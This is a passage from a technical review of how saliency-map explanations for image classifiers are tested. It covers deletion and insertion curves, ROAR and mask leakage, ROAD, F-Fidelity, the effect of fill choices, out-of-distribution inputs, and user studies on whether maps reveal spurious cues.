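| Plain gradient | 0.117 | 0.017 |

FullGrad and SmoothGrad refine the plain gradient. The adapted classifier gave the same label as the original for 99.6% of the digits, all the X-rays and 99.5% of a set of portraits labelled by hair colour.

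The researchers take this agreement as evidence that the adapted classifier is faithful to the original. On its own, this is weak evidence, because $f$ and $h$ agree on all real inputs and still work differently. DiET also deliberately changes how the classifier behaves on masked pictures. The X-ray result is stronger evidence, because the original classifier demonstrably relied on the planted patch, and DiET found it.

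Bhalla and colleagues also prove that the method recovers exactly the informative region if the classifier is the best possible one, it tolerates the chosen fill, and the informative region contains no redundancy. Two equal features violate the last condition because either is enough to predict the label. Most photographs violate it too, if small scattered sets of pixels are enough to identify the object. DiET also needs the complete training set and full access to the classifier, which an outside auditor may not have.

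### Correcting the outputs instead of the network

Methods from 2025 and 2026 change less. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025) focuses on calibration. A calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. A classifier can be calibrated for ordinary photographs but not for altered ones. The paper's method, ReCalX, corrects the confidence for the alterations an explanation uses. A longer version, *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025), analyses how poor calibration biases common removal methods and calls good calibration a prerequisite for reliable explanations.

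*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) freezes the classifier and trains one additional linear layer on its outputs. The paper argues that this simple correction greatly reduces missingness bias, which many researchers regard as a deep flaw in what networks learn. If that holds across many classifiers, the bias can be reduced without changing the original network.

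This kind of correction can use only the information left in the classifier's outputs. If masked photographs of a flatworm and a sea slug produce the same outputs, no function of those outputs can separate them. Calibration also doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. For example, a classifier that reported the overall frequency of each class for every masked picture would be perfectly calibrated, but its LIME map would be blank.

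### Training on the altered inputs as part of the definition

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build the requirement into the meaning of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful, by their definition, if it meets two conditions for a stated set of interventions and a stated tolerance:

- **Agreement.** The scores predict what happens to the output when someone carries out the interventions.
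- **Validity.** The model's training included the altered inputs, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

They wrote this for language models. Their own model, Steerling-8B, is trained on masked text to fill in the missing words, so a mask token is a natural stand-in for an absent word. Ordinary image classifiers have no comparable stand-in for missing pixels.

For images, the definition would rule out grey-square occlusion of an ordinary ResNet, even if the scores exactly predicted its response to every grey square. Janzing and colleagues would presumably disagree, since such scores correctly describe what the program does with its inputs. Taken literally, the second condition also excludes dropping tokens from a standard vision transformer, which never saw incomplete sets of tokens in training. Yet Jain and colleagues found that such a transformer behaves almost like a copy retrained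 with tokens missing. The same comparison can be used to check a network that somebody else has already trained. If the retrained copy responds to removal in the same way as the original, the missing training made little difference.

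## Testing an explanation by deleting pixels

Premise 4 concerns the tests researchers use to decide which saliency maps to trust. Most delete the pixels with the highest scores and measure how far the classifier's output falls. These tests work for any classifier and photograph because researchers don't need to know in advance which pixels the classifier relies on. But they run the classifier on damaged photographs, as occlusion and LIME do.

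### Deletion and insertion curves

The basic test is pixel flipping. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) gives the usual definition, which amounts to three steps:

1. Sort the pixels by their scores, highest first.
2. Replace the first $k$ pixels with a fill, run the classifier, and record the output for the class being explained.
3. Repeat this for larger and larger $k$, and compute the area under the resulting curve.

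If $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels and the test uses $K$ steps, the area is roughly

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_c\big(x_{\setminus T_k}\big)$$

A smaller area is better. If the probability goes 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, the average is 0.35. If it goes 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1, the average is 0.6, so the map that produced it scores worse. Petsiuk and colleagues, who developed RISE, call this test deletion. They pair it with insertion, which starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a larger area is better.

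These areas mean little without something to compare them with. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends two reference orders, though both are less reliable than they seem. One is random and represents a map with no information. The other is the best-scoring order found by brute-force search.

### Two reasons for a falling score

Suppose the classifier could simply ignore missing pixels, and let $r_c(x_S)$ be the probability it would then give to class $c$ from the remaining pixels $S$. The measured drop splits into two parts:

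$$p_c(x) - p_c(x_{\setminus T}) = \underbrace{p_c(x) - r_c(x_S)}_{\text{evidence lost}} + \underbrace{r_c(x_S) - p_c(x_{\setminus T})}_{\text{effect of the fill}}$$

The test measures only the sum. An ordinary network has no $r_c$, so we can't look up the two parts separately.

This would do little harm if the fill had the same effect whichever pixels it replaced, because every map would lose the same amount and their ranking would not change. The ranking can change only if replacing the pixels some maps pick out disturbs the classifier more than replacing the pixels other maps pick out.

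In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) ran pixel flipping on ImageNet photographs with VGG-16, a standard network, and included a random deletion order as a control. At first, random deletion lowered the network's score faster than deletion guided by Grad-CAM, but the effect faded as more of the picture disappeared. It occurred both when they filled the deleted pixels with black and when they used random noise.

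A random order removes isolated pixels, whereas Grad-CAM's order removes one connected region. The other maps in the experiment fit the same pattern. The three that did best, including the plain gradient, pick out scattered pixels, and the three that did worst pick out connected regions.

To separate the effect of the pixels' location from the effect of their arrangement, Wang and Wang deleted a random $n$ of the top $N$ pixels in each Grad-CAM map, with $N$ ranging from 15,000 to 30,000 out of 50,176. The deleted pixels therefore lay in the area that Grad-CAM ranks as important, but with gaps between them. On average, only a fraction $n/N$ of them belonged to Grad-CAM's top $n$, so they were a worse choice by Grad-CAM's ranking. Deleting them still lowered the score faster than deleting pixels in Grad-CAM order or in fully random order.

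The advantage over the Grad-CAM order was largest when about half of the $N$ pixels were deleted, which is also when a random pattern is most broken up. If each pixel is missing independently with probability $q$, the chance that exactly one of two neighbours is missing is $2q(1-q)$, which peaks at $q = 1/2$. Wang and Wang conclude that the arrangement of the pixels and the information in them both contribute heavily to the fall.

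No experiment can change the arrangement of deleted pixels while keeping everything else fixed. Scattered holes might also destroy more evidence than one large hole, because they damage every part of the object. But a missing pixel surrounded by intact ones is easy to guess, so scattered deletion should leave most of the evidence recoverable.

Deletion may also favour maps that find a classifier's weaknesses. In the tests in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), Integrated Gradients produced by far the steepest initial fall in the classifier's score, but the fall then stalled. The paper links this to adversarial examples, a problem that did not affect occlusion. The tests used simple inpainting to avoid visible artefacts, so a natural-looking fill does not rule out the problem.

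### A leaf-disease classifier

A paper on crop diseases shows how hard these scores can be to interpret. In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd from photographs taken in Bangladesh. It classified more than 99% of the test images correctly. They then tested its maps from Grad-CAM and a variant, Grad-CAM++, on 200 images.

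| Order of pixels | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| The two kinds of map | 0.356 and 0.340 | 0.932 and 0.925 |
| Random | 0.225 | 0.902 |

The maps scored better than the random order on insertion and clearly worse on deletion. Mandal and colleagues attribute this to the images, in which a leaf fills most of the picture and shows signs of disease all over, so the classifier doesn't need any one compact region. They consider insertion the more informative test for such images.

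The other possibility is that scattered holes disturb the network, which would explain both columns. A random order produces speckled pictures in both tests. If speckle lowers the output, the random order gets a better deletion score and a worse insertion score.

The paper's robustness tests make this plausible. The network's accuracy stayed above 90% for all but the strongest blur. With added noise, however, accuracy fell from 97.1% at the second of five strengths to 67.3% at the third and 20.2% at the fifth, so the network may well be sensitive to speckle too.

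The random-order scores also indicate that deletion and insertion almost certainly used different fills. If both tests used the same fill, deleting a random 30% of the pixels would produce the same kind of picture as restoring a random 70%. The deletion curve would then be the insertion curve run backwards, and the areas under the two curves would be equal apart from chance. Here the areas are 0.225 for deletion and 0.902 for insertion. Insertion started from a blurred picture, while deletion perhaps used a constant colour. On average, the classifier saw equally many original pixels, equally scattered, in both tests, so the fill between them moved the average probability from 0.90 to 0.23. Some of that gap must come from the blur, which preserves the colours of a diseased leaf, and some may come from disruption by the other fill.

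Two further checks with the existing network could distinguish between the explanations. The first is to fill each scattered hole with the average of its intact neighbours. This uses only what is left in the picture, so it can't add evidence about the disease. If the probability recovers, the evidence was still there and the holes had disturbed the network. If it stays low, Mandal and colleagues are probably right that random deletion removes evidence from the whole leaf.

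The second check replaces the random order with a fairer control. Someone could move the outline of the region that Grad-CAM highlights to another part of the leaf and delete the pixels inside it, leaving a hole of the same size and shape as deleting the highlighted region would. If both deletions lowered the probability equally, the evidence would indeed be spread out. A larger fall for the highlighted region would show that the map had located some of the evidence.

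### ROAR and mask leakage

Another approach is to make damaged images familiar to the network by training on them. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It computes a map for every training and test image, deletes the top-scoring pixels, trains a new network on the damaged training images and measures its accuracy on the damaged test images. If accuracy falls, the deleted pixels contained information that the new network could not get from the remaining pixels.

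The retrained network was trained on images with such holes, so their unfamiliarity no longer explains a drop in accuracy. But it is a different network, and it can learn to use evidence that the original ignored. ROAR therefore measures whether the deletion removed information from the image, not whether the original classifier used that information. Consider again the model $f = x_1$ with a second feature $x_2$ that always equals $x_1$. A faithful map of $f$ gives all the credit to $x_1$. If we delete $x_1$ and retrain, the new model uses $x_2$ and is just as accurate, so ROAR would give the faithful map the worst possible score.

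ROAR is also expensive. It needs a new network for every map method and every fraction of deleted pixels.

Its best-known flaw is mask leakage, in which the shape of the deleted region itself reveals the class. A picture with four pixels in a row is enough to show it. In class A, the first pixel is white and the others are black. In class B, the last pixel is white and the others are black. A perfect map gives the top score to the white pixel. Now delete that pixel and retrain:

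| Fill | Class A after deletion | Class B after deletion | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | grey, black, black, black | black, black, black, grey | 100% |
| Black | black, black, black, black | black, black, black, black | 50% |

With a grey fill, the new network can identify the class from the hole's position, so accuracy stays at 100% even though all the original evidence is gone. The perfect map then looks no better than one that always deletes the second pixel. A black fill makes the hole invisible, and accuracy falls to chance.

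Leakage can also make a useless map look excellent when a test keeps the top-scoring pixels and removes the rest. Suppose a map gives its top score to the second pixel for class A and to the third for class B. Both pixels are black in every image, so their values contain no information about the class. But if the test turns every other pixel grey, the position of the one black pixel identifies the class.

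*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2023) reports an example of this in VIBI, a method that trains one network to select pixels and a second to predict the label from the selection. The second network was 72% accurate when given a single pixel from an irrelevant part of the image and zeros everywhere else, because the first had learned to encode the label in the pixel's position.

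### Hiding the mask or randomising it

In the four-pixel example, the cure was a fill that blended in. Rong and colleagues built a test called ROAD around this idea in 2022. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise:

$$\tilde x_i = \sum_{j \in \mathrm{nb}(i)} w_{ij}\,\tilde x_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\mathrm{nb}(i)$ is the set of neighbours of pixel $i$, the weights sum to one, and pixels that were not deleted keep their own values. When neighbouring pixels are both missing, each appears in the other's equation, so a program solves all the equations together. Without the noise $\varepsilon_i$, the filled-in patch would be perfectly smooth, which would reveal where the hole was.

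Qin and colleagues say the fill is meant to minimise $I(X'; M)$, the information that the filled picture $X'$ reveals about the mask $M$. They object that this fails when very few pixels remain, because averages of a few distant pixels don't resemble a photograph. The same weakness affects large connected holes, whose interiors become featureless blurs. Scattered holes are easy to fill well, so ROAD only partly reduces the unfairness between scattered and compact maps.

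EVAL-X (Jethani et al., 2021) addresses leakage by training a separate evaluator on images with random pixels missing. It then uses this evaluator to judge the pixels that each map selects. Because the random masks are unrelated to the label, the evaluator can't learn to infer the class from the shape of the missing region. The test also needs far less training than ROAR, since one evaluator serves all the maps.

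According to Qin and colleagues, EVAL-X's inventors acknowledge that such an evaluator is hard to train well when there are many features. For a rough sense of why, suppose training keeps each of 1,024 pixels with probability one half. The number kept averages 512, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1024/4} = 16$. A mask that keeps only the best 5%, or 51 pixels, is almost 29 standard deviations below the average, so training will never produce one. Varying the fraction of pixels kept during training solves that problem, but random masks would still almost never keep a compact object and remove everything else. The evaluator can therefore still face unfamiliar pictures. Qin and colleagues add that pixels chosen with the help of EVAL-X are important to that evaluator, but not necessarily to other classifiers.

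The paper's own method, DoRaR, avoids retraining the classifier. It trains a generator to rebuild a complete picture from the selected pixels and gives that picture to the classifier. A second generator works from the rejected pixels. The selection is good if the first generator succeeds and the second, which lacks the selected pixels, fails. But the result depends on what the generators can learn to produce.

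### Fine-tuning on random masks and capping the damage

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, change both the training and the test so that their masks match. They first fine-tune a copy of the classifier on pictures with up to a fraction $\beta$ of their pixels missing at random. To test a map, they take its $s$ highest-scoring pixels and remove a random share $\alpha$ of them, but never more than $\beta$ of the whole picture. For a picture with $d$ pixels, the share is

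$$\alpha^{+} = \min\!\Big(\alpha,\ \frac{\beta d}{s}\Big)$$

In a picture of 1,024 pixels, a test might remove half of a map's top set, up to a cap of 10% of the picture's pixels. It would remove 50 pixels from a top set of 100. For a top set of 512, half would be 256, but the cap lowers this to 102.

In their experiment with Grad-CAM, Wang and Wang removed random pixels from within a map's top set. This leaves gaps between the deleted pixels whatever map they come from, so compact and scattered maps are easier to compare.

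Zheng and colleagues made maps with a known correct ranking by replacing increasing proportions of ordinary maps with random noise, from 0% to 100%, so the noisier map should always rank lower. They then checked how well each test recovered this order. The table shows rank correlations for tests that remove the important pixels, where −1 means the correct order and +1 the exact reverse. R-Fidelity is an earlier test that also removes pixels at random from the top set but uses the original classifier. SmoothGrad-Squared averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the picture.

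| Maps and images | Plain deletion | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, plain deletion ranked the noisier maps higher, and ROAR almost exactly reversed the correct order. Adding noise to a Grad-CAM map breaks its connected region into scattered pixels, so the plain deletion result looks like the effect that Wang and Wang described. Zheng and colleagues attribute ROAR's failures to leakage and possibly to incomplete training. Leakage would favour the noisier maps, because deleting pixels according to a clean Grad-CAM map leaves a hole with a recognisable shape, which noise breaks up.

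F-Fidelity did best overall, but R-Fidelity matched all three of F-Fidelity's perfect scores without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement in this experiment therefore came from removing pixels at random within the top set. Fine-tuning helped only in the hardest case, where the order was still not fully correct.

The four tests that removed the least important pixels first, by contrast, all recovered the correct order on both image collections when Zheng and colleagues combined the results over all removal levels.

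The capped test also estimates how many pixels matter. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the measured drop increases as $s$ grows to the size of the most important group of pixels. Once $s$ passes a certain size, the drop shrinks again because the capped number of deletions is spread over more and more unimportant pixels.

The main objection is that noisy copies of one map are an easy test. Real comparisons involve different methods, such as Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, whose correct ranking nobody knows. The fine-tuned copy is also not the classifier that made the decision, though it should be closer to that classifier than a network trained from scratch on one method's deletions.

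### How the fill decides the ranking

The choice of fill would affect rankings even if no picture could be unfamiliar to the classifier. Take the linear score $3x_1 + x_2$ for a picture with $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.9$, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Replacing the first pixel with black lowers the score by 1.8, and replacing the second lowers it by 0.9, so a good map should rank the first pixel higher. With mid-grey, 0.5, the drops are 0.3 and 0.4, and the order reverses, because each fill changes the picture differently. Wang and Wang make the related point that a gradient map can be correct and still do badly on this test. In a linear model, the gradient gives each pixel's weight, but deletion with black measures weight times brightness.

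Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much such choices matter for real networks. They combined five fills, four superpixel sizes and two versions of ResNet-50 to make 40 variants of the test. The fills were the average colour, patches from other training images, a colour taken from the same image, a classical inpainting algorithm and a diffusion model. In each variant of the test, they ranked five attribution methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet photographs.

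The 40 versions produced 17 different rankings with the most important superpixels removed first, and 23 with the least important removed first. Blücher and colleagues point out that someone could promote almost any method by choosing a version in which it wins. The fill affected the classifier's response to damaged pictures more than the size or shape of the superpixels did.

To judge the fills, they removed superpixels in random order and averaged the probability of the original class. A high average means that the classifier can still use what remains. The diffusion model was the most reliable fill by this measure. With the least reliable fills, the random order beat established attribution methods. Reliability also depended on how the classifier was trained. Unlike the standard version, a ResNet-50 trained on heavily altered images stayed confident when much of a photograph was a flat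 colour.

However, a high average has two possible causes. The fill may not disturb the classifier, or it may put the deleted evidence back, as a good inpainter can. Blücher and colleagues offer one piece of evidence for the first cause. In a vision transformer, diffusion fills had almost the same effect on the output and internal activity as leaving out the patches, which adds nothing to the image.

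Their remedy is to combine the two directions. If $A_{\text{most}}$ is the area under the curve when the most important superpixels go first, and $A_{\text{least}}$ the area when the least important go first, the symmetric relevance gain is

$$\mathrm{SRG} = A_{\text{least}} - A_{\text{most}}$$

A random order scores zero on average. If a fill lowers the output by the same amount whichever superpixels it covers, that amount appears in both areas and cancels. With this measure, the 40 versions gave only 7 different rankings, which differed mainly in the order of neighbouring and low-ranked methods.

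Different versions of the measure can agree on a ranking and still be wrong. If a fill disturbs the classifier more when it covers scattered regions than when it covers compact ones, its effect would not cancel completely, and the measure could consistently favour the wrong map.

Maps also still score somewhat higher on this measure when they are made with the same fill as the test. When the test used classical inpainting, Shapley values computed with that inpainting scored 0.47, and those computed with the average colour scored 0.40. Both scored higher than the best method that does not remove anything, which scored 0.35.

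Tests published in 2026 used different fills. Kavak and Wachinger used the average colour, and Mandal and colleagues inserted pixels into a blurred picture. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, used zeros and then repeated the deletion test with blur. Their images were maps of defects on semiconductor wafers, where zero means background, so zero is a more natural blank there than black is in a photograph. They paired each of four classifiers with a suitable kind of explanation map. For the transformer ViT-Tiny, this was attention rollout, which combines attention weights across the network's layers.

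| Classifier and map | Deletion with zeros | Deletion with blur |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

ViT-Tiny fell from a clear first place to third. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a small cluster of defects leaves enough of it for the classifier to recognise, so a map that located the cluster precisely scores worse. They conclude that a faithfulness score is a property of the classifier, map and fill together. Each row also uses a different network, so the comparison mixes differences between maps with differences between classifiers.

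Changing the images had a similar effect. On the wafers, RISE scored between 0.091 and 0.130 for all four classifiers, far better than the maps in the table. On photographs of industrial products, it did worse than the native maps for three of the four. RISE hides regions the same way the test with zeros does, so it should have had an advantage on both sets of images.

Sarpong and Commey also report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. Deletion and insertion scores can conflict even with the same fill. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025), which set missing pixels to zero, Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score and the worst insertion score of 11 existing attribution methods, for both networks and both image collections tested. Integrated Gradients tends to select scattered pixels,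 so a shared sensitivity to scattered patterns could again explain both results.

### The same output by another route

Zhang and McMillan's main finding is that a damaged picture can bring back the original prediction by activating parts of the network that had little to do with it at first. The test then gives a high score to a map that doesn't show how the classifier reached its decision.

To see how far this can go, they wrote an optimiser that adjusts a nested series of masks to make the insertion curve as high as possible, without changing the classifier. This method is close to the brute-force reference order that the CLEVR-XAI study considered itself a valid explanation. The resulting maps had the highest insertion scores in their study, but they consisted of disconnected fragments.

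They then examined which parts of the network supported the score. For each photograph, they switched off channels in a late layer one at a time, always choosing the channel whose loss lowered the predicted class's probability most, until the probability had halved. They repeated the insertion test with those channels still off and calculated

$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score with the channels off}}{\text{insertion score with the channels on}}$$

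If a map restores the prediction through the original channels, switching them off should hurt and $\rho$ should be low. These are the results for ResNet-50 on 3,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Map | Insertion | Deletion | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 |
| Optimised masks | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |
| Optimised masks with ClipGrad | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 |

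The optimised masks kept 82% of their insertion score with the channels that had mattered most for the original photograph switched off. Switching off the same number of random channels changed every map's score by less than 1%, so the difference comes from which channels were off.

A second experiment started from an entirely black image. The optimiser made convolutional networks predict the requested class for 93% to 100% of the targets, and a vision transformer for 99.5%. With no photograph to supply evidence, the pattern of the masking must have produced the predictions. This resembles mask leakage, but it happens in the original classifier, without retraining.

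The paper's remedy is ClipGrad (last row of the table), which blocks any optimisation step that would push the network's internal activity further from its values on the undamaged photograph. ClipGrad brought $\rho$ down to the level of ordinary maps and cut the success rate on black images to about 0.1%, while the insertion score stayed slightly above Grad-CAM's.

The optimised masks were built to exploit the insertion test, and their poor deletion score would have revealed this. The experiment shows that a high insertion score alone isn't enough to rule out rerouting. It doesn't show that maps from established methods depend on rerouting to the same degree, because $\rho$ was between 0.36 and 0.46 for the methods whose values Zhang and McMillan compare in detail.

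Zhang and McMillan's measure also has an out-of-distribution problem. Setting channels to zero can put a network into an internal state that no photograph would produce, and every insertion step changes the internal activity to some extent. They therefore use $\rho$ to compare maps and set no threshold for calling a map faithful. They demonstrated the exploit only with black, blurred and single-colour fills, and suggest that more natural alterations, or ROAD's neighbour averages, may be harder to exploit.

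## Testing explanations on unfamiliar images

Occlusion and deletion tests turn ordinary photographs into unfamiliar images, but some images are unfamiliar without being altered. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier labelled a liver scan "truck" with high confidence. Someone who asks for an explanation of that label might want to know which pixels raised the score for "truck". They might also want to know why a classifier of animals and vehicles gave such a confident label to a liver scan, which is because the scan lies outside anything the classifier learned.

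A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that influenced the classifier's output, but it doesn't directly show whether the image is out of distribution. An attribution method computes the map from the classifier $f$ and the image $x$, while whether $x$ is out of distribution depends on the process that produced the training data. Two different training sets could in principle lead to the same $f$, and the maps for $x$ would then be identical even if one set contained many images like $x$ and the other contained none. A map might still give indirect signs that an image is unfamiliar, for example if maps for unfamiliar images tended to be scattered or to highlight the background. Several research groups have tested whether such signs exist and whether people notice them.

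### Clothing shown to networks that never learned it

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked which faults in a classifier a saliency map can expose. They sort the faults by where they enter:

- **Data contamination.** The training images or labels are faulty, for instance because every bird appears in front of a blue sky.
- **Model contamination.** The network's weights are faulty, for instance because a programming error has reset some of them.
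- **Test-time contamination.** The input is faulty, for instance because it is out of distribution.

The out-of-distribution test used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Four networks received the same pictures: one trained on Fashion-MNIST, one on handwritten digits, one on birds and dogs, and one on ImageNet. The test compared the explanation maps from the last three networks with those from the first.

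The structural similarity index (SSIM) estimates how alike two pictures look. It is 1 for identical pictures and near 0 for unrelated noise. Rank correlation compares the pixel rankings in two maps. Each entry below gives the SSIM and then the rank correlation, averaged over 190 pictures.

| Method | Trained on digits | Trained on birds and dogs | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.70 / 0.00 | 0.70 / 0.00 | 0.57 / 0.00 |
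| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 / 0.00 | 0.70 / 0.00 | 0.67 / 0.00 |
| LIME | 0.46 / −0.01 | 0.72 / 0.18 | 0.50 / 0.01 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.51 | 0.82 / 0.08 | 0.80 / 0.25 |

Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the plain gradient that passes back only positive signals. For most methods, the two maps looked fairly similar but ranked the pixels in unrelated orders. This can happen if both maps trace the outline of a shirt against its black background but differ in which parts of the shirt they mark as important. Adebayo and colleagues warn that judging such maps by eye may be misleading, because a map from a network that has not learned to recognize clothing can look much like one from a network that has.

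The near-zero rank correlations would be hard to use as a warning that an input is unfamiliar. Computing them requires a second network that has learned clothing, and anyone who had that network would use it instead. Woerl and colleagues also found that low agreement is common between networks trained on the same images. Without the rank correlation between two networks that both learned clothing, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the unfamiliar input.

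The maps did better at exposing one fault in the training data. Adebayo and colleagues placed all their birds in front of sky and all their dogs in a bamboo forest. The resulting network distinguished sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, and its maps highlighted the backgrounds. For all 15 methods, the maps' similarity to the correct answer was between 0.78 and 0.98. But the researchers had made that answer partly from maps, because they weighted the background by the network's map of the empty scene. When they weighted the background evenly instead, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08.

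Another test used a training set in which 10% of the images had swapped labels. Maps for a mislabelled image looked much the same whether the network had trained on the right label or the wrong one, with an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99, so the maps are little help in finding wrong labels. They may still be faithful, since a network that has memorised a dog as "bird" could rely on the same parts of the dog.

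The model contamination test reset the layers of an ImageNet network to random values, starting from the top. Guided Backpropagation and several related methods kept producing nearly the same maps, so those maps can't reflect what the upper layers compute.

### What people did with the maps

In the same study, 54 people took the role of quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of several dog breeds at a time, with the predicted labels and saliency maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier for sale. The table shows median ratings for three kinds of map.

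| Classifier | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the out-of-distribution condition, participants saw dogs of breeds that the classifier had never learned. They declined to recommend the classifier because its labels were wrong, and they rarely mentioned the maps. They judged a classifier whose top layer had been reset in the same way. Only people who can already name the breed can judge a classifier by its labels. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that users might behave differently on a task in which they have no expertise, which is when an explanation would matter most.

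The classifier that relied on backgrounds is more revealing, because the maps were the best clue to its fault. Most participants said the maps did not highlight the part they expected. Some recommended the classifier anyway, and the group as a whole rejected it less firmly than the other faulty ones.

Participants could at least see that something was odd about a dog classifier that looked at bamboo. A radiologist may not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied cues that the user doesn't know about. They used X-rays of hands and knees as well as photographs of dogs, and attached one of three cues to a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had not assigned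 to that class $j$, and measured

$$\Pr\big[\text{label of } x \text{ with cue} = j \;\big|\; \text{label of } x \neq j\big]$$

A network counted as reliant if this probability was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

They then compared maps in three situations. When a reliant network is given a tagged image, the map should highlight only the tag. For untagged images, they compared the reliant network's map with a normal network's, since a user who doesn't know about the tag may only inspect untagged images. When a normal network is given a tagged image, a map resembling the reliant network's would be a false alarm. These are the SSIM values for hand X-rays.

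| Method | Tagged image, reliant network against ideal map | Untagged image, reliant against normal | Tagged image, normal against reliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The first column supports using maps to confirm a suspicion about a visible cue. The blurred background was much harder to detect, even for someone who knew about it. The last column shows that normal networks' maps also gave some weight to the tag, so a highlighted tag doesn't prove that the network depends on it.

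Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the middle column that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag. Only Guided Backpropagation clearly supports this conclusion, because its maps for the two networks look nearly the same. The other three methods score below 0.4, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale, so their maps did change. But a user would have only the reliant network's map and nothing to compare it with. The change would also have to stand out from the ordinary differences between networks.

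A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, supports their conclusion more directly. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. On the same five-point scale, uninformed participants with SmoothGrad maps gave the classifier that relied on a spurious cue a median rating of 3 and the normal one 4. Participants who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The maps may have made people a little more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among informed participants, the median with SmoothGrad was still 3. Only TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user names, lowered it to 2.

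Other experiments asked people to predict what a classifier would do. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Alqaraawi and others in which saliency maps improved people's understanding of a classifier but helped little in predicting its output on new images. Their later paper cites a large study by Nguyen and others in which maps helped people no more than the most similar training images did. Training images have an advantage for unfamiliar inputs, because if the closest match to a liver scan is a lorry, the user can see that the training data contained nothing similar.

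### Benchmarks with a known answer

Experiments with planted cues work because the researchers know what the classifier should rely on. Several benchmarks extend this approach by using images constructed for the test.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* uses computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions about them, such as what colour the small cube is. If it answers correctly, it must have used the cube, so a good map should put most of its score there. The test measures the share of a map's total score that falls on the right object. The images are complete and come from the training distribution, so the results don't depend on how the network responds to damaged images.

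| Method | All correct answers | Very confident correct answers | Correct answers, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.82 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that contributed to it. Grad-CAM was one of the two worst methods in this benchmark, although it gave the steadiest maps in the experiment by Woerl and colleagues. Integrated Gradients scored 0.27 with a black baseline and 0.71 with a grey one that matched the background. The researchers chose settings such as the baseline by comparing scores, but nobody can compute these scores for a photograph whose correct map is unknown.

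A high score here also doesn't guarantee that a method will pass other tests. The best version of LRP follows the rules of Deep Taylor decomposition, and Deep Taylor maps were among those that hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues reset the upper layers of an ImageNet network. A method can therefore find the relevant object well and still be insensitive to part of the computation that produced the answer.

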